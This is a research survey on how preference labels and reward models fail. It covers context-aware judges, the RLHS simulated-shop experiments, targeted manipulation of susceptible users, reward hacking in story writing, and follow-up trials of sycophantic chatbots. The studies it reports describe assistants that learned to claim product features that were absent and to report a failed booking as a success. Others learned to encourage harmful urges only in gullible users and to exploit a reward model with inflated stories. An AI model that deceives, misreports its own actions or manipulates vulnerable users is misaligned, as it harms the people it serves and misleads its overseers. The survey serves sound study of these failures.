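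Part of that drop may have a cause other than stubborn defaults. Some of the pairs that a model gets wrong without the criterion will be hard to judge or have doubtful labels, and the model would do worse on those anyway. We can't tell from this design how large that part is. The preference-reversal data avoids the problem because each pair of responses appears under both contexts and is equally hard to read in each.

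Jin and colleagues' training results are consistent with those of Pitis and colleagues. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary preference pairs and on pairs with a written criterion, and it scored 85.8% on text, excluding ties. When they trained it without the pairs that had a criterion, it scored 62.3%, lower than the 74.0% the original language model scored as a prompted judge. Ordinary preference training may therefore have made the model less responsive to stated criteria, although the change from judge to classifier could also explain some of the drop.

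### Giving judges the missing context

When users leave out important context, the labels become less reliable, as does the reward model. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models, and three AI models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. "Is coffee good for you?" is an example, because the answer depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions and plausible answers, about nine per query, to supply the missing context. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important.

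Human and AI judges then compared responses from three pairs of similarly ranked language models. In the first condition, neither the models nor the judges had the context. In the second, the judges compared the same responses with the context, as in the tests above. In the third, the models also had the context when they wrote their responses.

The researchers measured agreement as the average share of judges who sided with the majority. Five judges tossing coins would average about 69% on this measure. Without context, the five AI judges' agreement was 64–73%, close to chance. Adding context, with the responses unchanged, raised it to 75–81%, clearly above chance.

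The evidence for human judges is weaker. Agreement among the three judges rose from 66–71% to 71–75%, but three judges choosing at random between two responses would average 75%. Judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the chance figure somewhat. Only one of the six increases across the two context conditions was statistically significant, and it came from a condition in which the responses had also changed.

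Giving the AI judges context also changed which language model they preferred. They favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without context, but GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when they judged the same responses with context. The leader also changed in the other two comparisons, though one of the original leads was only 0.3 points. The human judges kept the same favourite in all three comparisons, but their preferences reversed in two of them once the language models also had the context and could tailor their responses to the user.

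Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges check a response against each stated fact and pick a winner based on small differences, whereas people are more willing to call a tie. If so, the AI judges' larger shift doesn't only reflect better use of context. An AI judge may treat the nine questions and answers placed next to a query as a checklist and give weight to every item, even though people considered about a quarter of the questions unimportant. On the other hand, both human and AI judges cited style and other surface features less often when they had the context, by 5 to 7 points, which is a desirable change.

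### Stated motives and styles of refusal

A user's purpose can also reverse a preference. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 requests that are harmless or worrying depending on the motive. For example, someone who asks for classic jokes may be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to adapt into insults. The researchers prepared five replies to each request: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, "partial compliance" and a full answer. A partial compliance reply sounds cooperative but stays general and leaves out the usable details, and the user isn't told that they are missing.

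They scored these fixed replies with five classifiers and GPT-4o as a judge. For the harmless-looking requests, most of the reward models ranked full or partial compliance highest when the motive was benign and refusals highest when it was malicious. This is strong evidence that reward models can respond to context when a sentence states it outright. The models agreed less on a second set of requests that looked harmful from the start, where two of them ranked the full answer first whatever the motive.

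Zheng and colleagues compared these rankings with ratings from 480 people, each of whom played both benign and malicious users. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 3.45 points lower for a bare refusal than for a full answer, about 2.7 points lower for a redirection or a refusal with reasons, and 1.41 points lower for partial compliance. They therefore preferred partial compliance to the other alternatives to a full answer, but the reward models often ranked it last. The researchers conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance.

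That conclusion depends on whether users' satisfaction is the right standard. Participants were happiest with full answers even when they were playing someone with harmful plans, and a developer would not want to train on that preference. They also rated each reply right after reading it, before trying to use the information. They rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, although partial compliance is designed to conceal that something is missing. A person who needed the details might feel differently an hour later. The low scores from reward models could come from a modelling fault or from raters who noticed the vagueness and disliked it.

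### Context that nobody states

All the edits so far state the context explicitly, usually in a sentence or two next to the request. But the user with the sore knee mentioned the blood thinner ten messages earlier and never said that it mattered. A reward model that passes an editing test may still overlook such a fact, particularly since some judges become less accurate as the context gets longer.

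Many personalised reward models have to infer what a user likes from past comparisons, each labelled to show which response the user chose. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reversed the labels on selected comparisons without changing the text. The history now indicated the opposite tastes, yet only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

The reward models did use the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised a Qwen-based model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a user from their earlier questions, which would work in training but fail with a new user. Changing the prompt did not help. Their own method, which uses each labelled choice to update a small set of the model's weights, beat existing methods by up to 5.9 points. Pitis and colleagues had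 more success with examples when GPT-4 Turbo first turned them into a written profile, so models may struggle more to infer preferences from labels than to apply them.

Sometimes a model should ignore part of the context it is given. *PairPref* (2026), which tests assistants rather than reward models, keeps a user's request and standing preference the same and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide one answer but not the other. A reward model that treated every stated fact as a requirement could do well on the criterion tests above but badly on a test like this.

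All these designs also require someone to know in advance which reply the new context favours. A pharmacist can determine this in the painkiller example. In the example of the student with the problem set, an experimenter could mention the exam in three weeks and check whether the hint's score rises relative to the worked solution's, but would still need data from real students to know which reply leads to better results.

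## Training experiments with immediate feedback

Researchers can avoid waiting for real outcomes by building a small simulated world in which they know how every choice turns out. They can train a policy on the approval that users give at the end of a conversation, then check how well the users' choices worked out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated online shop in *RLHS*. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", their proposal for collecting feedback after a simulated outcome.

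### Foresight value and hindsight value

When a conversation with an assistant ends, the user acts on their beliefs about the world. Liang and colleagues define two ways to value the conversation. The *foresight value* is how well the user expects things to go, based on those beliefs. The *hindsight value* is the expected result of the user's actions according to a separate model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant said.

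Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, s the facts, and U(s, z) the expected utility for a user who acts from state of mind z when the facts are s. Then

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the separate model P(s)

The assistant's replies affect z, which appears in two places in the first formula. A reply can therefore raise the foresight value by helping the user act better or just by making the user more optimistic, but only better actions raise the hindsight value.

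Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. If the assistant says so, the user buys nothing, which is worth 0. If the assistant falsely claims that one of them has it, the user is 90% sure the claim is true and buys that television. A suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, so the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the separate model is accurate, the hindsight value is −1. A user who gives feedback before the television arrives will prefer the assistant that made the false claim.

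### The simulated shop

Each scenario offers three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. Every product has a price and eight features, and the assistant receives a table that lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The user can't see the features, and in some versions can't see the prices either, but has one absolute requirement. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user. It talked to the assistant and then bought one of the products or nothing. The utility rule is:

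- 0 if the user buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A user who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore gets 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

The simulated user produced training data by comparing the assistants of two shops 10,000 times, each time picking the more satisfactory service. With immediate feedback, it chose based on the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained small assistants either with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale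 from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose and utility fell. By the end, at least 71% of the PPO assistant's users were buying a product that didn't meet their requirement. This figure is a minimum, derived from the fact that such a purchase is the only outcome with negative utility. On average, the assistant's users would have done better by leaving the shop immediately. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and online courses.

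The problem comes from the feedback, since it also occurred with DPO, which has no separate reward model that could mispredict the simulated user's choices.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature that the user wanted. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the table listed it as absent, and in 20.9% where the table didn't specify it. After training on immediate feedback, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that training did little to confuse the model about the features, but made its claims depend much less on its beliefs.

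The training also made half-truths more harmful to users. In a regression on users' results, a true but misleading statement was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it. The loss associated with unsupported claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. A judge who checks each sentence against the product table would catch an invented feature but could easily miss a misleading selection of true ones.

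The damage was mostly limited to the shop, where misleading half-truths became 57.8% more frequent. In a broader test with 100 assistant roles, they became only 7.9% more frequent.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant had one requirement and could ask about the feature or the price, or decide whether to buy. After deciding, participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers used the returns to measure regret.

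| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings are practically equal. Ratings varied by about one point from person to person, so with 100 people per group, chance could easily produce a gap several times larger than 0.05. A company that tested the two assistants on immediate satisfaction would have found no clear difference between them.

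People believed the false claims and acted on them, but their first ratings gave no sign of it. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, those ratings had no significant correlation with utility. This matters more than the later fall to 2.65, which is less surprising because people lower their rating when they learn that their television lacks the one feature they needed.

Nobody spent real money, and the assistants' replies were written in advance. The study had only ten scenarios, with ten people per assistant in each, so it is closer to ten tests than to 200 independent ones. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, so "after the outcome" meant a few minutes later at most.

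In a separate check on the simulated user, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of shops. The simulated user agreed with the majority on all ten, but with so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 75%.

### Why an imperfect simulator can help

Developers can rarely wait for the real outcome of every conversation, so RLHS uses a language model to simulate it. The simulation will sometimes be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that it can still help because its errors don't depend on how the assistant described the product. The assistant can't get a better simulated outcome by sounding more confident.

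Suppose a good purchase is worth 1 and a bad one −1, and the simulator reports the wrong outcome at random 20% of the time. The good purchase then gets an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the bad one gets −0.6. The gap is smaller, but the good purchase still scores higher on average, as it will whenever the simulator is right more than half the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same small model they used as the assistant, utility after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

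The argument fails if the errors aren't random. Although a policy can't change how the simulator rates a product, it can change which product the user buys. If the simulator wrongly rates extended warranties as good value, the policy will learn to sell them. The simulator also has to be independent of the conversation in practice. If it reads the assistant's false claim and treats it as true, the policy gains from the claim just as it did under immediate feedback.

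Partial hindsight also leaves out options the user never hears about, as one of the paper's examples shows. A user wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained on partial hindsight mentions only the $950 one. The user buys it, learns that the racks do adjust, and is satisfied. The utility is 770/950, or about 0.81, and nothing in the feedback reveals the cheaper dishwasher. The feedback is still based on incomplete information, as it is with raters who see only part of what happened, even though it comes after the purchase. The researchers also tried "oracle" hindsight, in which the user sees everything, but few real buyers learn that much.

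The paper's theorem about hindsight covers a different source of error, which is stopping the simulation too early. If rewards at each step lie between r_min and r_max, and the rater sees N steps of the future, the difference in value between two options is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 2.2 at N = 20 and 0.09 at N = 50. Feedback therefore approaches the ideal as the horizon grows, but the guarantee is weak when important effects come late. The bound does not account for a simulator that predicts the wrong outcome.

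The shop is also easy to simulate because the outcome is settled before the conversation begins. The product table lists whether a television has 8K resolution, so a rater with that table could have caught the false claim immediately. The experiment is therefore better evidence about missing information than about distant consequences. To simulate the student's exam, a model would have to predict how much a person learns from a hint, which it couldn't look up in a table.

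### When only a few users are easily influenced

None of the shop's users could see the features, so all of them were vulnerable in the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without a separate reward model.

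In the first experiments, all the users could be led to rate bad replies highly, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, got an error that the user couldn't see, and learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the assistant learned to encourage them.

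In the next experiment, as few as 2% of the users in that second setting rewarded encouragement. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Feedback from the majority didn't prevent this because the assistant could treat the two groups differently. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anybody else. Using it on everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but using it only on the susceptible 2% raises the average by 0.02. The researchers got the same result when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible, so the assistant could use other clues to identify them.

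Sensitivity to context, which counts as a merit in the input-editing experiments, made this harm possible and also hard to detect. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language.

Two remedies had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely reporting success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

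Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users' instructions. Their experiments therefore show that models can learn during training to find and exploit such a weakness, but not how many real users have it. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was no more common than with one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves. A longer horizon helps only if the later reward measures the user's interests better, and a later thumbs-up may not.

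### Other audiences, and real ones

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) extended this work to simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages, and the researchers trained two language models on the winning messages. After one version of the training, the simulated social media users preferred Qwen3-8B's posts to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

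The paper's summary describes this as an increase of 188.6%, which hides how rare the problem remained. Approval and dishonesty also did not always rise together. Llama-3.1-8B's posts also became more popular after the same training, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In one of the sales experiments, Qwen gained practically no sales while its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, or from about nine messages to fifteen in a test of 1,024 products. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between trained and untrained models, which suggests a general tendency, but the individual figures are shaky.

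Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. What the model learned from simulated buyers therefore carried over to people to some extent.

*PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users in conversations with language models. Real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, and became only slightly more sycophantic as the conversation went on. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, and the difference from real users grew with each turn. Experiments that depend on simulated users' preference for agreement may therefore exaggerate the problem. This criticism applies less to the shop experiment, because its main effect depends on users believing a factual claim, and real shoppers believed it too.

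Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models for Meta's chatbot on the reactions of real users. They built a classifier reward model to predict whether a reply would get a "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to the chatbot's messages, and combined its score with those of separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The model trained with the largest weight on love reactions received 28% more of them from real users than the baseline did, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and under strong optimisation it started ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

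Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. That correlation doesn't show that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more users, let alone help them. The researchers also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder for a reward model to predict.

### A reward model that never saw the story

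An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) seemed to show people being misled, but it turned out to have a simpler fault. A policy answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. After training with a general-purpose reward model, its answers were no more accurate, but the share that human evaluators misjudged rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original study's code. The reward model never received the story, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy received only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough to answer the question. When they gave both the full story and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to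 72%.

To separate the two changes, they kept the newer model and cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They don't dispute the general risk, which they think has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

In this case the input was at fault, and fixing it was enough to make training improve accuracy. In the shop case, however, the reward model could have learned to reward the false claim even with the whole conversation as input, because the approval it was trained to predict was mistaken.

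### Faults that grow in long stories

None of these experiments tests whether long outputs stay coherent, since sales talk and booking messages are short. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* also covers story writing. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on prompts from LitBench. The reward came from a LitBench classifier trained on Reddit votes. For a measure separate from the reward, they used a creative-writing benchmark in which another language model grades 96 stories on 22 criteria.

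With this reward alone, the reward model's score kept rising. The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8.

The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories with their reward scores and looks for faults that are common among the higher-scoring ones. It can propose one new penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every story against the current list, and each fault it finds costs half a point:

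reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of faults found

The penalties work as a rough diary of what the reward model was encouraging. These are eight of the 15, with the step at which each first entered the list:

| Step | Fault |
|---|---|
| 25 | The story runs well past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and added epilogues |
| 30 | One confrontation after another repeats the same pattern |
| 40 | The stakes grow to a planetary or cosmic scale |
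| 50 | Paragraphs of sentimental reflection follow the natural ending |
| 95 | An opponent gives in after one short speech |
| 100 | The plot turns into the history of a movement that transforms society |
| 110 | A character's name changes partway through |
| 180 | Each revelation sets off another explanation |

The changed name is a plain failure of coherence, like the staffing plan that doesn't match the budget. The repeated confrontations and endless epilogues are structural faults, which a reader would notice only after following the story for some time. The cosmic stakes are closer to a matter of taste. (The step numbers come from the run with penalties, so they record when GLM 5.2 described a fault, which may be later than when the fault first appeared.)

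One possible cause is that the reward model was judging stories unlike those it was trained on. If few of its training stories were as long as 2,500 words, it had learned little about how a story of that length should end. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The run with penalties peaked higher on the benchmark, at 62.1, and finished at 60.5. Its average reward-model score late in training was lower, 10.93 against 12.19, so the other run had gained its extra reward in ways that reduced quality as the benchmark measured it. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmark, which may have favoured the penalised run. In a parallel experiment on counselling, two other judges confirmed the advantage of penalties, but the paper reports no such check for stories. The evidence for the decline without penalties is stronger, because GLM 5.2 had no part in that training.

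Some of the damage was not visible in any single story. By the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. This repetition is a fault only across hundreds of outputs, so a rater who sees two stories at a time has no reason to object to the word.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward model, using the counselling task. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had one of the faults they had discovered to the original set of roughly 30,000, then trained a new reward model. With the new model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the faults that the policy exploited were new. The old reward model was right on 78.5% of held-out comparisons and the new one on 78.6%, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem with either model.

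## Trials that follow people after the conversation

The shoppers in the RLHS trial found out within minutes whether they had bought the right product, but advice about a marriage or a career can take weeks to turn out well or badly. So researchers have to contact people again to learn whether their approval of a reply predicts how they fare.

The trials below bear on the labels that reward models learn from, though none of them tests a reward model. The researchers compared assistants, often one language model under different instructions, and trained nothing on the participants' ratings. If people like replies that leave them worse off, their labels contain a feedback fault. Immediate labels are good enough if the replies people like also serve them well later, and developers then don't need to wait for later outcomes.

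### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots often tell people who ask for advice that they did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the poster's side 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

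The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read either a reply that backed them or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the source 6 to 9% more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They also became more convinced they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43 and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in the live chats, and 21 to 28% less willing in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or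 admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

Cheng and colleagues took all these measurements right after the reply, so the results show people's intentions rather than their later behavior. The "dependence" in the title likewise refers to people's stated willingness to use the model again. The study had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each story, so they couldn't know who owed an apology.

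In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Participants with a chatbot each had 12 conversations on topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or cutting off a friend.

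Across sessions, people who used the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and felt better understood than people who used the neutral one. But over the same weeks they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference is small and comes from a measure that the researchers had classed as exploratory. They found no significant difference between the two groups in time spent with others, emotional well-being or intellectual humility.

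Another experiment in the same paper most closely resembles a preference comparison. Five hundred people talked briefly to all three chatbots, which were unlabeled, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score affirmation highly.

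### Advice that people acted on

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) studied ordinary advice, without deliberate flattery. A representative sample of 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, in one of eight conditions that varied how cautious, practical and personalised the advice was. A control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

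By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Even when the recommended step had high stakes, more than 60% said they had taken it.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies (a difference of 0.09). At follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Using the immediate scores as labels would have favoured the hobby chat because of a difference that soon disappeared. That error is milder than the one in the RLHS shop, where the immediate ratings hid a real harm.

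Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation helped. It also covered one conversation per person, relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

Giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who got personalised advice also had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those who got non-personalised advice, though no higher than the hobby group.

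### Five days with a personalised assistant

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) made personalisation its main question. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand, and the control group's received no information about the user. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days and passed at least one attention check.

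Personalisation made no detectable difference to most of the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. Neither personalised group felt closer to the chatbot than the control group did, described their conversations as more intimate, or regretted their disclosures and decisions more. To test over-reliance, the researchers had the chatbot suggest uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible uses than the control group did. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful from day to day.

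These null results don't rule out small effects. The researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), but ended up with about 330. They also asked about regret right after the last conversation, before most decisions about a relationship could have had consequences.

On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, but the survey group caught up over the following sessions, so the first day's results alone would have been misleading. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people are put off by a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon. But the memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, so the instructions about how to personalise may have caused the initial reluctance.

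After five days, the control and memory groups reported being less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group did not, and its comfort with experts differed clearly from the control group's. Every group used a chatbot, so the design can't establish that the chatbot caused the decline.

### Help with practice and results without it

Researchers can use an exam to test whether a hint serves a student better than a worked solution. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or with no AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI than students who had never had access.

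Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, which largely removed the loss. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this is not evidence that the hints produced a gain over having no AI.

AI help doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's average of 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points above the control group's average of 50.0%.

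The few students who instead had the chatbot do the work for them scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group on their first essays. A week later, writing without AI, they scored 0.14 standard deviations below it. A judge comparing the first essays would have favoured help that left no lasting advantage. But these were only about seven students, 9% of the AI users, and they chose to work that way, so they may already have differed from the rest. Firmer evidence comes from randomised experiments. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards using a tool to learn rather than to get answers, and later test scores rose in four of them.

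### What it costs to wait

A follow-up survey can't provide a label until the outcome has occurred, and some people never answer. Luettgau and colleagues lost about 5% of participants between sessions, Akbulut and colleagues nearly 10% over five days, and Ibrahim and colleagues 15.7% of their chatbot groups over three weeks. All of these participants were paid volunteers, and a product's ordinary users would probably answer less often.

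Dropout distorts a comparison when the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other. If the 15.7% who left the sycophantic group were one point less satisfied with their social life than those who stayed, while those who left the neutral group were typical of it, the true gap between the groups would be about 0.16 points wider than the measured gap of only 0.19. Dropout rates were similar across the three chatbot groups, which makes such a difference less likely but doesn't rule it out.

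Asking people whether they regret a decision is more direct than asking how satisfied they are with life. However, people can only regret a choice if they have some idea of how the alternative would have gone. If a chatbot convinces someone that a quarrel was entirely their friend's fault, that person may never regret not apologising, however long the researchers wait. A delayed rating can then be wrong for the same reason as the immediate one. The friend's account would help, but none of these trials collected it.

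A test taken without AI avoids that problem, since a student who feels well taught can still fail it. It works only for testable skills, and short tests are imprecise. Contractor and Reyes's first test had five questions, so one lucky guess raised a score by 20 points.

Even a perfect test gives noisy labels, because so much else affects how a person fares. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, steering students towards hints was worth 0.18 standard deviations on the exam, by Contractor and Reyes's account. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student from the hint group beats a random student from the unrestricted group with probability

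Φ(0.18/√2) ≈ 0.55

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. A label based on one such pair of students would therefore favour the wrong kind of help 45% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at all, a researcher would need nearly 500 students in each group. A reward model can average out random noise like this, but only with far more examples. At the pay rates in *Tailored to you*, one person's five days cost roughly $50.

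### Early signs of late results

Developers would save most of this expense if an early measure reliably predicted the later result. Practice scores didn't do so in the mathematics trial, where they rose while exam scores fell. Homework speed may be more useful. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an analysis of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which estimates that homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students took up AI. Contractor and Reyes report that the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Very quick homework might therefore be a warning sign, although the students weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

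An early sign also has to predict which *reply* does better, and not just which *people* do better. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, those who followed the advice about a problem had improved more at follow-up than those who didn't, by 0.11 on the well-being measure. This makes following advice look like a good early sign. But it went with better well-being in the hobby group too, perhaps because people who are ready to change their lives both take advice and feel better. Even if following the advice caused the whole 0.11, the extra 16 percentage points of people who did so would raise the group's average by only

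0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02

which is too small for a trial of that size to detect.

Researchers can ask raters to predict long-term benefit without waiting to observe it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. These raters ranked replies to requests for help with self-discipline, once for overall effectiveness and once for likely long-term benefit. They ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies on Reddit, and the gap was wider for long-term benefit. In a second study, human replies polished by a language model ranked first for overall effectiveness, while polished GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit.

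The wording of the question can therefore change which reply gets the "preferred" label. Kumar and colleagues didn't check what happened to the people who had asked for help, so we don't know whether the new label is better.

### A mode for long-term well-being

*Position*, a paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls on providers to offer at least one widely available mode that they optimise and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge success at once.

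Well-being here means how much a conversation supports a person's functioning and life over time, rather than their mood when it ends. One example is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply is that the other person is probably just busy. That may be a good answer once, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and no comparison of single replies would penalise it.

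Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A *concierge* carries out requests, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with the user, and a *coach* challenges the user when it matters. The coach would have to justify any disagreement briefly, using evidence or the user's own stated goals, and the user could overrule it. Providers would disclose what they optimise each role for and repeat the same well-being tests after major updates.

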